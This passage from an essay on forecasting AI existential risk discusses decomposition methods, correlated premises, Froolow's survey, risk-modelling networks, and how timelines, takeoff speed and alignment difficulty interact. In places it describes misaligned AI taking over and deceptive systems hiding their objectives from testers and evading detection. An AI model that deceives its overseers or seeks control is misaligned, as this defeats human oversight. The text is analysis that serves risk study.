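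More importantly, an incomplete list biases the two methods in opposite directions. Carlsmith's premises are together enough for a catastrophe but may not all be necessary, so the product of their probabilities is too low if he has missed another route to catastrophe. Each survival story is enough for humanity to survive, but if the list omits other ways to survive, the product of the probabilities that the stories fail is too high. The philosopher Leonard Dung therefore treats the first product as a lower bound on the risk and the second as an upper bound.

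He suggests a possible missing story in which many superhuman systems exist, some or all of them misaligned, and none can take over because the others would stop it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied that they would happily add a fifth story of this kind, although they mostly had in mind aligned systems restraining misaligned ones. If this fifth story had a 20% chance of working after the others failed, the moderate optimist's total would fall from 6.25% to 5%.

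They accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. An unlisted reason is possible but fairly unlikely. This comparison is too generous to their method. People have often seen friends miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligent AI, so it is much harder to know whether a list of four or five stories covers most of the possibilities.

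### Using more than one decomposition

Dung recommends using both kinds of estimate. If a person's lower bound comes out above their upper bound, at least one of their answers must be wrong. Carlsmith's 5% and Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% conflict in this way, but that only shows that the two people disagree. For the test to reveal an error, one person has to make both estimates, using the same deadline and definition of catastrophe. Leaving some time between the estimates helps keep the person from adjusting the second to match the first.

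Suppose a forecaster estimates a 5% risk of catastrophe from a chain of premises and a 20% risk from a list of survival stories. The two figures are compatible, and she can narrow the range by estimating what the chain and the list each leave out. If she thinks a third of the risk lies outside her chain, the 5% becomes 7.5%. If she thinks humanity would still survive in half of the futures where every listed story fails, the 20% becomes 10%. She can then compare both figures with a direct estimate she made before splitting the catastrophe into stages or listing survival stories.

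If the figures are still far apart, averaging them would hide the inconsistency. She should instead look for a conditional probability that the two calculations imply but that she never stated, as Carlsmith did before he raised his estimate. If she finds it implausible, she should revisit the answers that produced it.

She should also allow for the chance that her argument is flawed, particularly if her total is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated probability is the probability of the outcome if the argument behind it is sound. Thorstad's total was one in five million. If there were a 1% chance that his argument was mistaken, and a 5% risk of catastrophe in that case, the total would be at least one in two thousand. That is still low, but it is 2,500 times his estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that his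 argument is mistaken.

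## How to calculate with premises that move together

Links between premises can make the total risk estimate several times larger, even if the probability of each premise stays the same. The example below uses illustrative numbers, not estimates about AI.

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if six premises are all true, and each has a 60% chance on its own. If the premises are independent, the chance that all six hold is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

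Now suppose they have a common cause, an underlying fact that makes them true or false together. We live in either a "hard" world or an "easy" one, with an even chance of each. In the hard world every premise has a 90% chance, and in the easy world every premise has a 30% chance. Within each world, the premises are independent. Each premise still has a 60% chance overall, because 60% is the average of 90% and 30%. But the chance that all six hold is now:

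0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 26.6%

That is more than five times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the hard world, where all six premises hold 53% of the time. They almost never all hold in the easy world. Grossi's example of four safety layers with the same unknown chance of failing works the same way, but with a continuous range of worlds instead of two.

### What supposing the earlier premises true should do

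The chain rule gives the same 26.6%. A forecaster doesn't know which world she is in, but each premise is three times as likely to be true in the hard one. If she supposes that the first premise is true, her credence in the hard world should rise from 50% to 75%. Her credence in the second premise should then be 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%, or 75%. Each further premise she supposes true should raise her credence in the hard world again.

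| Premise | Chance of the hard world, given the earlier premises | Credence in this premise, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 37.8% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 88% | 33.2% |
| 5 | 98.8% | 89% | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 26.6% |

A forecaster who assigns 60% to each of six premises has ignored what she would learn by supposing the earlier ones true. But if she has already raised her credences in the later premises to reflect this, she shouldn't raise the total again because the premises are correlated, since that would count the correlation twice. Correlation is therefore a reason to raise Carlsmith's 5% only if he didn't suppose the earlier premises true when he chose his figures.

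Real credences won't rise this neatly. A later premise may start out much less likely than an earlier one, and assuming the earlier premises are true may raise its probability only from 20% to 40%. A low probability late in a chain therefore doesn't show that someone made a mistake.

### The same worlds from the pessimist's side

Suppose instead that people survive only if all six premises are false, so that any one of them is enough for ruin. Each premise has a 40% chance of being false. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. With the hard and easy worlds it is:

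0.5 × 0.1⁶ + 0.5 × 0.7⁶ = 5.9%

Almost all of this comes from the easy world, much as the chance that humanity becomes far more competent than Soares expects sets a minimum for his estimate of survival. The common cause raises both the chance that everything goes wrong and the chance that everything goes right, and makes mixed outcomes, with some premises true and others false, less likely.

How much this matters depends on how different the two worlds are. In every row below, each premise has a 60% chance overall.

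| Chance of each premise in the hard world and the easy world | All six true | All six false |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% (independent) | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| 70% and 50% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 80% and 40% | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% and 30% | 26.6% | 5.9% |
| 100% and 20% | 50.0% | 13.1% |

A weak common cause changes the result little, so a critic who says that the premises are correlated also has to say how strongly.

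When premises are positively correlated, optimists and pessimists both go wrong if they multiply probabilities as though the premises were independent. Suppose each of six premises is 60% likely to be true. An optimist who thinks a catastrophe requires all six multiplies six figures of 60% and gets a risk of 4.7%, which is too low. Correcting for correlation raises it to 26.6%. A pessimist who thinks any one is enough multiplies six figures of 40% and gets a chance of survival that is too low. The same correction lowers the pessimist's estimate of risk from 99.6% to 94.1%. Most of the gap between the two estimates remains because the two sides disagree about how many things have to go wrong, which doesn't depend on how the premises are correlated.

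### When the links are unknown

Someone who knows only the separate probabilities can still put limits on the total. For *n* premises with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

The upper limit holds because the premises can't all be true more often than the least likely one is. The lower limit assumes that, as far as possible, the premises fail in different futures. With six premises at 60% each, the limits are 0% and 60%. The probability that all six are true is 60% if they are always true or false together. It is zero if, for instance, exactly three or four of them are true in every future.

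Limits this wide are mainly a warning. Such limits are more useful when each premise is very likely. If six premises each have a 95% probability, the probability that all six are true is at least 70%, however they depend on one another.

Knowing how often each pair of premises holds together isn't enough to calculate the chance that all of them hold. A forecaster also needs an account of why the premises go together. In the two-world example, any two premises are both true 45% of the time. A forecaster who knew that figure for all fifteen pairs, but nothing about the two worlds, could only place the chance of all six between zero and 41.5%. The chance would be zero if, for example, exactly five premises held in 54% of futures, exactly four in 22.5% and none in the rest, with each premise equally likely to be among those that fail.

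### Doubts about the numbers

A forecaster may also doubt whether 60% is the right figure for a premise. This doubt is easy to confuse with dependence between premises, but its effect can be very different.

Suppose she thinks the right figure for each premise is either 90% or 30%, with even odds. In the two-world example, one coin toss set the figures for all six premises. If she instead tosses a separate coin for each, her total could range from 0.07%, if every coin gives 30%, to 53%, if every coin gives 90%. The most likely result is three of each, which gives 0.9³ × 0.3³, or 2.0%.

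There are several ways to average these possible totals:

- The mean, weighting each total by its probability, is 4.7%.
- The median, with half of the probability on either side, is 2.0%.
- The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the totals and converts the result back, is also 2.0%.

The mean is exactly what she would have got by multiplying six figures of 60%. If her doubts about different premises are unrelated, the mean of the product equals the product of the means:

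E[p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆] = E[p₁] × E[p₂] × … × E[p₆]

Independent doubts do not change the mean, however unsure she is about each figure. They do spread out the possible totals unevenly, because very low figures change a product much more than very high ones, as they did with Thorstad's total. About two-thirds of the tosses give a total of 2.0% or less, and a few give totals large enough to bring the mean up to 4.7%.

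The mean is also the credence she should have that the catastrophe will happen, because the overall probability is the risk in each case multiplied by the chance of that case, added up over all the cases. The geometric mean can be badly wrong for this purpose. It is still 2.0% when one coin is used for all six premises, although the chance of catastrophe rises to 26.6%.

### Froolow's attempt to dissolve the risk

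*Dissolving AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) argued that uncertainty about the inputs makes AI risk much lower than most people who worry about it think. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer with a background in health economics, entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for changing its views on AI.

Froolow borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens when reasonable estimates imply there should be many. Froolow explained their point with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tossed a coin and made ten billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average would be five billion, but finding no aliens wouldn't be surprising, because the coin had a half chance of landing tails.

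Froolow asked 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Alexander's blog for six probabilities adapted from Carlsmith's premises, leaving out timelines and adding a question about whether people would deliberately set an AI to cause extinction. A simulation then picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six, so a product might combine one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment. After 5,000 rounds, just over half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or higher.

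The headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Froolow converted each probability *p* into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), took the geometric mean of those odds and converted the result back into a probability. The essay and the discussion below it contain several other totals from the same survey.

| Calculation | Total |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 simulated totals | 1.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds of each respondent's own total | 2.3% |
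| Mean of the 5,000 simulated totals | 9.65% |
| Product of the mean answers to the six questions | 9.74% |
| Mean of each respondent's own total | 17.3% |
| Product of the six answers after pooling each by geometric mean of odds | 18.7% |

The third and fourth rows are almost equal, as they should be when a simulation draws each answer independently. Allowing for uncertainty did not lower the mean. Froolow presented the result as a fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, but the 18.7% comes from pooling the answers to each question before multiplying, and the 1.6% from pooling after multiplying.

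Commenters objected to using 1.6% as a probability of catastrophe. One noted that the simulation gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than the 1.6% given for all worlds.

Another commenter, who worked at the FTX Foundation but wasn't speaking for it, illustrated the objection with a bet. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and the bet pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is 25%, so taking the bet gains you $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9%, and someone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

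Froolow replied that there were reasonable arguments for either average and that the spread of totals mattered more. Some people, including some of the essay's critics, defend using the geometric mean of odds to pool forecasts from different people. But the critic with the button would use it to pool the answers to each question, and then take an ordinary mean over the remaining uncertainty.

Mixing forecasters' answers at random is a separate problem. In an example from the comments, Aida gives 10% to each of six stages and Bjorn gives 99%. Multiplying the stages gives totals of one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn, with a mean of 47%. Picking each stage's answer from one or the other at random lowers the mean to 2.6%, because most of the simulated forecasters agree with Aida about some stages and with Bjorn about the rest. If Aida and Bjorn disagree because they have different pictures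 of AI, these mixtures represent views that neither of them would find plausible.

Froolow called this the strongest argument against the method. In the survey, keeping each person's answers together raises the mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, though part of the difference may be due to some respondents skipping questions. The headline estimate is also sensitive to a few very low answers. When Froolow removed outliers, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

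Froolow was right that the spread can matter for decisions. Suppose houses in a neighbourhood have a 10% average chance of catching fire each year, but a house that Smith wired has a 50% chance and any other has a 1% chance. A homeowner who must buy insurance today without knowing who wired her house should use 10%. But finding out would be well worth it, since she would then know whether to replace the wiring.

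The survey can't show whether AI risk is like this. Two respondents could both answer 50%, one because they think survival depends on luck that nobody can predict, and the other because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible. Only the second believes there is something to find out, but the simulation would treat their answers identically.

### Models that include the links

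A more direct approach is to include the links between premises in the model. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) does this for AI that repeatedly improves itself and seizes control. It uses fault trees, which engineers draw to show what combinations of events cause a failure, and influence diagrams, which also show where people could intervene. A fault tree can include both steps that must all happen and alternative routes to the same outcome, so its builder doesn't have to treat the whole catastrophe as purely conjunctive or purely disjunctive.

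*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) is the most ambitious map of the wider debate, and Froolow hoped the project would resolve doubts about the structure of these models. It extends an earlier diagram by the researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. It covers possible paths to high-level machine intelligence, how its abilities might grow, what safety research could achieve, and several kinds of failure, including takeover and loss of control.

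Each hypothesis in the map is a node. An arrow from one node to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes it. For example, whether an advanced AI is agentic affects how likely it is to try to design a successor, which affects how fast takeoff could be. In the two-world illustration, an arrow would run from a single node, the kind of world, to each of the six premises.

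Drawing the arrows is easier than assigning probabilities to them. Even the illustration needs up to thirteen numbers, one for the chance of the hard world and two for each premise. A yes-or-no node that depends on five others needs 32, one for each combination of their answers. The MTAIR team planned to ask experts for these numbers and let users substitute their own. But *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, treats this as related but distinct work and asks readers how to proceed. The 2022 report describes an initial version of the software that can accept probabilities but is still far from providing a tested estimate of the risk.

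Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, tried to make this kind of modelling faster. Meyer's system, AMTAIR, uses language models to turn a written argument into a map of its claims, then adds probabilities to make a Bayesian network. In this diagram of nodes and arrows, each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of answers at the nodes that point to it. Meyer used the system on Carlsmith's argument and reports that it does weeks of work in minutes, but calls the extraction imperfect and the validation preliminary.

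Carlsmith's argument also shows why automation can't supply every probability a full network needs. His six figures include the chance of high-impact failures if alignment is hard, but not the chance if alignment isn't hard. Somebody has to estimate the missing numbers, because a language model's guess isn't evidence about AI.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, says that Bayesian networks still have the weakness that it is hard to get well-calibrated numbers from experts. It also says that they are good at showing how the variables depend on one another and at updating the estimate as evidence arrives. If the first two premises in the illustration turned out to be true, a forecaster who treats the premises as independent would raise her estimate from 4.7% to 13%, while one who allows for the common cause would raise hers from 26.6% to 59%.

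Researchers have made more progress on AI-assisted cybercrime, where they can measure some of the inputs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes that an attack succeeds only if every step does. It links the steps to AI systems' scores on tests of hacking ability, which partly explain why a system that is good at one step tends to be good at others. The scores serve the same purpose as the hard and easy worlds, but people can observe the scores.

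*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that Bayesian networks suit unprecedented risks because they don't require a history of catastrophes. That is true, but without one, more of the numbers have to come from judgement. For existential risk, there is also no test score that could reliably distinguish a world where alignment is hard from one where it is easy, partly because a misaligned AI might deceive its testers, as Carlsmith fears.

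### A procedure

One person can still use the main idea without special software:

1. Write down which combinations of premises would cause a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a single multiplication for every case hides differences between mechanisms. It separates existential outcomes that follow a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't, such as gradual disempowerment, and adds their probabilities. Any other split works too, as long as no future counts twice.
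2. Name one or two facts that could make several premises true together. Choose facts that evidence could bear on. "Safety methods that work on weaker systems will also work on stronger ones" is more useful than "the problem is easy".
3. Describe a small number of worlds in which those facts differ, and give each world a probability.
4. Within each world, estimate every premise on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. If the premises still seem strongly linked for some other reason, split the world again.
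5. Multiply the premises within each world, multiply the result by that world's probability, and add the answers. This is the mean.
6. Work out the overall probability of each premise from the same numbers. If they imply 80% for a premise that seemed 60% likely, revise one or the other.
7. Change the least certain numbers and see how far the total moves. Report the total for each world alongside the mean, so that readers can put in their own probabilities for the worlds.

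In the last step of the illustration, if the chance of the hard world is 20% instead of 50%, the risk falls from 26.6% to 10.7%. If it is 80%, the risk rises to 42.5%. The easy world contributes less than a tenth of a percentage point in each case, so two people who accept the rest of the model should focus further argument on which world they are in.

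## How timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty depend on one another

Timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty affect one another, but not always in the direction people expect. AGI arriving soon, a fast takeoff and a difficult alignment problem all sound like parts of the same bad future. Yet a gradual takeoff could bring AGI sooner, and it could also be a sign that alignment will take more work.

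### Hard problems and short deadlines

The intrinsic difficulty of alignment is how much work a solution requires. Its practical difficulty is how hard it is to finish that work before somebody deploys a dangerous system. A problem that needs ten years of research may be manageable if people have thirty years and nearly hopeless if they have two. Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty covers some of both, because how hard it is to build an aligned system at a given date depends on what researchers have learned by then.

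A fast takeoff increases the practical difficulty of alignment. Participants in an online exchange about AI governance discussed whether it is also related to the intrinsic difficulty. The original post described three possibilities: ordinary training might produce aligned systems by default, alignment might need extra methods that researchers could develop for systems like today's, or safety might require provable alignment. The post treated these possibilities as independent of when takeoff begins and how fast it goes.

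A critic answered that a discontinuity would make alignment harder as well as more urgent. Pessimists such as Yudkowsky expect that when AI abilities start generalising much further, whatever kept the systems correctable will stop working. The systems might suddenly become deceptive, with no intermediate stage to study. On this view, the jump in ability is a large part of why alignment is hard. Someone who expects smooth progress has less reason to think that ordinary methods will suddenly fail.

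A jump could also leave researchers without AI help in preparing for it, if AI becomes useful for alignment research only after the jump. To use that help afterwards, they would need the AI to be trustworthy before they had worked out how to make it so.

People often conclude from the same evidence that alignment is difficult and that takeoff will be fast. Pessimists who use the evolution analogy to argue for difficulty also use it to argue for speed, since a modest change in brains seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Anyone who finds the analogy weak therefore has reason to lower their estimates of both alignment difficulty and takeoff speed.

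But a discontinuity wouldn't necessarily make alignment difficult, as the critic accepted. AI might become good enough to do most of the necessary alignment research before the jump. That order is plausible, though not guaranteed.

Speed and continuity matter for different reasons. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a fast takeoff leaves society little time to respond, or to coordinate once the danger is clear. A discontinuous takeoff could push abilities past existing safety measures in a single step. Even if takeoff is fairly fast, continuity would help developers use each generation of AI to align the next, for example using GPT-5 to align GPT-6. This works only if the older system is trustworthy and the gap between generations is small enough for its help to be useful.

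Extra time is valuable even to someone who thinks it might not be enough. In another discussion, a sceptic said that alignment is much easier in a slow takeoff only if no fatal problems would stay hidden despite the extra time. Someone replied that extra time helps as long as there is some chance that no such problem exists. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a fatal problem that nobody would find in time, however slow the takeoff. If there isn't one, people have a 30% chance of succeeding in a fast takeoff and an 80% chance in a slow one. Their overall chance is then 18% in a fast takeoff and 48% in a slow one. Slowing down therefore adds 30 percentage points, compared with 50 if there were certainly no hidden problem.

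### Does a gradual takeoff bring AGI sooner?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that slower takeoff leads to shorter timelines. If AI improves gradually, people will have useful but limited systems for years before AGI, and those systems will speed up the research that leads to it. In a sudden takeoff, AI contributes little until shortly before AGI, so humans have to do nearly all the earlier research without its help, which takes longer.

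Kokotajlo accepts this effect but points to an opposing one. He thinks timelines depend mainly on how much training AGI requires. If it requires a lot, AGI will take longer to reach, and the remaining progress will also be more gradual. Slow takeoff and long timelines would then tend to occur together because they have the same cause.

Suppose AGI needs another 20 years of research at today's pace. In the sudden case, AI gives no help along the way and AGI arrives in 20 years. If limited AI instead doubles the pace of research from the halfway point, AGI arrives in 15 years, which is Christiano's effect. But progress might be gradual because AGI needs 40 years of research. With the same doubling at the halfway point, it would then arrive in 30 years. AI's help would save ten years, but AGI would still arrive later than in the sudden case.

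Christiano's and Kokotajlo's arguments can both be right. Christiano assumes that the difficulty of building AGI is fixed and considers what gradual progress would cause. Kokotajlo considers what a forecaster should infer about that difficulty from learning that progress will be gradual. A government deciding whether to encourage early, limited systems needs Christiano's answer, because its decision won't change how hard AGI is to build. A forecaster combining premises needs both answers and has to judge which effect is larger.

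Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI forecasting at Planned Obsolescence, thinks people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect to wait longer for AI that fully automates science. She adds that a slower takeoff leaves more room for acceleration before that point, which is the same effect Christiano describes.

Today's pace of AI progress is evidence about the speed of takeoff only to the extent that the same things limit both. This weakens the cruder argument that if AGI is coming soon, progress must be fast, so takeoff will be fast too. The governance post gives two counterexamples. AI might quickly become good enough to free people from almost all work, then stall until somebody invents a different approach, which could lead to either a fast or a slow takeoff. Or the cost of computing might make progress very slow until AGI arrives, after which AGI could improve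 itself almost immediately or hardly at all.

Growth in hardware is another reason to doubt that longer timelines are always safer. If researchers discover the missing idea after decades of building more and better chips, they can run the new system on all of them at once, which could produce a faster takeoff than an early discovery would have.

### What a change of mind about timelines should change

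In 2022, Kokotajlo and Christiano discussed how much else depends on timelines. Christiano put the chance of a "singularity", meaning something like an economy that doubles in size every year or two, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He asked whether shorter timelines should change his disagreements with Yudkowsky.

Kokotajlo thought most of the disagreements would survive. But he said that if Christiano gave a singularity by 2030 a 50% chance instead of 15%, he should also expect:

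- a faster takeoff, more likely to happen in one place
- less competence from governments and society, and less success for coordination and policy
- less progress on alignment, including on understanding what happens inside AI systems
- a smaller chance of really useful warning shots
- a significantly higher total risk

To explain why, he described what he took to be Christiano's median future. In 2035 humans are still in control, and huge numbers of cheap, clever AI systems work for them. These systems aren't yet an existential threat because they lack a few crucial skills, such as pursuing goals over long periods. They have caused minor disasters, policymakers take the danger seriously, and there are probably treaties. Alignment research has had 13 more years and has perhaps ten times as many brilliant and experienced researchers. The singularity is still at least five years away.

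Kokotajlo thought humanity would have a better than even chance in that world. He was more pessimistic because he expected AI to arrive sooner and improve faster, leaving less time for this preparation.

His argument can seem to conflict with the chain rule. In his Open Philanthropy review, Aschenbrenner gave a 25% probability that APS systems will be possible by 2070. Raising that to 100% and keeping his other estimates the same increases their product only from 0.5% to 2.1%. This is the correct update if he learns nothing else, because his other estimates already assume that APS systems will be possible by then.

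But people are unlikely to learn only that. Someone who becomes sure that APS systems will arrive by 2070 has usually come to expect them much earlier, which is more specific than the premise. Aschenbrenner's later answers cover every arrival date from 2021 to 2070, so they should be averages weighted by how likely he thought each date was. If most of his 25% fell in the later decades, those averages mostly reflect scenarios with decades to prepare.

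Suppose, for illustration, that he gave a fifth of that 25% to arrival before 2035 and the rest to later dates, and put the risk of catastrophe at 6% if the systems arrived early and 1.1% if they arrived late. The average risk is then about 2.1%, which is consistent with his actual answers. If he then learned that APS systems would arrive before 2035, he should raise his total from 0.5% to 6%, nearly three times the figure from the mechanical update.

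Kokotajlo is therefore right that the answers should often move together, but how far depends on how much safer a late arrival would be. Some of his updates are better supported than others. An early arrival leaves governments less time to prepare, but it doesn't make them less able to act in an emergency. If AGI arrives soon, its builders will probably use methods close to today's, so current alignment research is more likely to apply to it. If AGI takes a long time to arrive, the field could change enough to make much of this research useless.

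### Expecting AGI soon and a slow transformation

People with short timelines can still give low estimates of risk. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about existential risk now expect AGI very soon but think AI will take a very long time after that to transform the world. She thinks they still disagree with people who are more worried mostly about timing, but now the disagreement is over how fast the world will change after AGI arrives.

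Because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are vague, Cotra proposes measuring takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year.

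| View | What happens after AI automates the intellectual work | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Physical technology changes little for some months, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days | AI first improves its own software until it is vastly superhuman |
| Slow takeoff | The world becomes unrecognisable within years, with visible changes beforehand | AI can't improve itself very fast until machines also do the physical work of producing it |
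| No takeoff | Research goes modestly faster, or just avoids slowing down | Automation is one more innovation of the kind that sustains ordinary growth |

Even the slow takeoff in this table is very fast by historical standards. Two people who both predict AGI in 2028 and a slow takeoff could mean very different things. One might expect a transformed world by the mid-2030s, while the other expects economic growth to rise by half a percentage point.

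Cotra argues that this disagreement accounts for many others. The first country to build AGI could probably impose its will on everyone else if a six-month lead in AI put it centuries ahead in weapons, but not if its weapons were only slightly better. A misaligned system could cause human extinction if it could easily design a plague and machines to keep itself running without people. Slowing AI down also matters more in a fast takeoff, because an extra year or two would let people adjust to the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

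Someone who expects no takeoff can therefore give short timelines a probability near 100% and still reach a low total estimate of risk. They would assign low probabilities to disempowerment and perhaps to high-impact failures, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption also applies. Evidence that AGI is near would barely change their estimate, because they already expect it.

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Cotra thinks that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to use the term for a milder kind of AI. They then seem to expect a long takeoff, but some of that time passes before what others would call AGI arrives. Forecasters can avoid this problem by giving dates for specific achievements, such as AI doing all the work of a materials scientist.

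Her measure could miss the start of a fast takeoff, because in that scenario physical technology barely changes while AI improves its own software. For some months, the world outside AI companies would look much as it would without a takeoff. Someone watching factories and laboratories could rule out the slow scenario but could not tell a fast takeoff from none. To do that, they would also have to watch how quickly AI improves at AI research.

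### When slow takeoff means harder alignment

Everything so far suggests that a slow takeoff should lower the risk by giving people more time. In a 2025 discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant tried to calculate whether that time would be enough, assuming an AI company spends 5% of its resources on preventing takeover and 95% on making its systems more capable.

In the first of the calculation's two steps, the company has to build an AI that it can trust with all its safety work. The participant guessed a 70% chance of failure if companies spend the 5% as he or she expected, and about 25% if they spend it ideally. According to a later edit, one of the inputs to the 70% was too pessimistic. Even so, the gap between the two figures suggests that practical difficulty depends heavily on how companies use their time, not just on how much they have.

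In the second step, the trusted AI has to keep its successors aligned while the other 95% of the company's resources make them more capable. The participant supposed that this would take a large group of AI researchers 20 years of work, which they would finish in six months because each thinks 40 times as fast as a human. The participant gave a 65% chance that far more capable systems would arrive within six months.

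But the researchers would also improve during those months. If later generations worked about three times and then ten times as effectively, they could finish in time as long as the far more capable systems took more than about two and a half weeks to arrive. The participant put the chance of this at perhaps 80%. If the work took 100 years instead of 20, the researchers would need about three months under the same assumptions.

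The participant admitted that these numbers are rough guesses. After working through some examples, the participant also suspected that alignment might have a harder time keeping up with capabilities than expected, even with reasonably aligned AIs doing the work. The calculation is still useful because it shows that people need to do enough alignment research, of high enough quality, before capabilities reach a dangerous level. They need more of it if the problem is hard, and a fast takeoff reduces how much they can do.

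Another participant pointed out that the calculation treated these two quantities as unrelated. Takeoff is slow if extra research effort yields only small improvements in AI. This might happen because theories and small experiments reveal little about large systems, so researchers have to learn by slow, expensive trial and error. Alignment researchers would have the same problem. The difficulty that slowed takeoff and gave people more time for alignment would then also make alignment take longer.

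The effect on the total depends on where a person starts. Suppose a forecaster measures research effort in powers of ten. She is unsure both how much will be available and how much people will need, with a standard deviation of one power of ten for each, so each could easily be ten times higher or lower than her middle estimate. People succeed if the effort available exceeds the effort needed. If *m* is the average gap between them in powers of ten, *r* is their correlation, and both follow a bell curve, then:

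P(success) = Φ(m ÷ √(2 − 2r))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table compares an optimist, who expects ten times the effort needed (m = 1), with a pessimist, who expects a tenth of the effort needed (m = −1).

| Correlation between effort available and effort needed | Optimist's chance of success | Pessimist's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 72% | 28% |
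| 0 | 76% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 6% |

A positive correlation makes both people's estimates of the risk more extreme. The optimist was mainly worried about futures in which takeoff is fast and alignment is also harder than she expects. The correlation makes those futures rarer, which lowers her estimate. It also makes futures with slow takeoff and easy alignment rarer, and because the pessimist was relying on those, the pessimist's estimate rises. Someone whose middle estimates are equal stays at 50% whatever the correlation is.

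The argument about discontinuities implies a negative correlation between the effort available and the effort needed, because a jump in ability could both shorten the time available and break the existing safety methods. This correlation raises the optimist's risk estimate from 24% to 28% in the first row, but lowers the pessimist's from 76% to 72%. A pessimist who argues that fast takeoff and hard alignment tend to occur together therefore has a reason to be slightly less pessimistic, unless the same argument also changes the middle estimates. It usually would change them, because someone who thinks a discontinuity is likely will expect less time.

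Both correlations could be real. The participant who had made the calculation mostly accepted the argument for a positive correlation, but noted that intelligence might have a small, simple core that people could discover largely from first principles. That would make takeoff fast and alignment hard. If there is no such core and progress depends on a long series of experiments, slow takeoff and laborious alignment would naturally go together. Which correlation a forecaster should use depends on how likely she thinks each case is.

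It also depends on whether alignment research resembles the rest of AI research. Capabilities researchers can test their ideas on existing systems, while some alignment researchers try to prevent problems that only future systems will have. One participant expected this difference to shrink once AI is good enough to take over safety work. The other thought part of it would remain because deceptive systems are unusually hard to study, since they try to avoid detection.

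However, some safety research doesn't have to wait for a deceptive system. Researchers can instruct or train a model to misbehave and then test whether their safeguards stop it. They can also study how existing networks represent information. The more safety work is like this, the more likely it is that whatever speeds up or slows down capabilities research does the same to safety research.

The correlation is worth including, but in most of the table it matters less than the middle estimates. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 increases the optimist's chance of success by eight percentage points. Learning that alignment needs ten times as much effort as she thought would lower her chance by 26 points, from 76% to 50%.

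### Reading the pace of progress

New results usually bear on one of these links more than the others. When the AI Futures Project cut its estimates of how long AI time horizons take to double, from about 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, this most directly affected timelines. Going from tasks that take a person a day to tasks that take a working month of 20 days requires a little over four doublings, or about 24 months at the old rate and 17 at Kokotajlo's new estimate of 4 months per doubling.

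The effect on takeoff is less direct. A steady doubling time, however short, describes continuous progress. It would support a fast takeoff only if it kept shrinking as AI did more of the research. But it could also shrink for a while because companies are increasing their spending, which can't keep growing at the same rate forever. A forecaster who sees progress speed up therefore needs to know why before changing her view of takeoff.

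Measures of how much work AI does inside AI companies are more relevant, but AI can do a large share of the work while speeding up research only a little. If programming takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the team finds results only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half of the work still takes as long. Choosing experiments and waiting for them to run could hold up progress long after AI writes nearly all the code. If AI then speeds up those steps too, the pace could rise abruptly after the earlier, modest increase.

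None of these measures directly shows how hard alignment is. An AI that completes longer tasks could be more useful for safety research and also more capable of hiding its objectives. Better evidence would be whether safety methods developed on one generation of models keep working on the next without much repair. If they do, continuous progress is giving researchers a chance to learn. If they keep failing, a slower takeoff would give people more time but would be less reassuring, because each new generation would bring more work.

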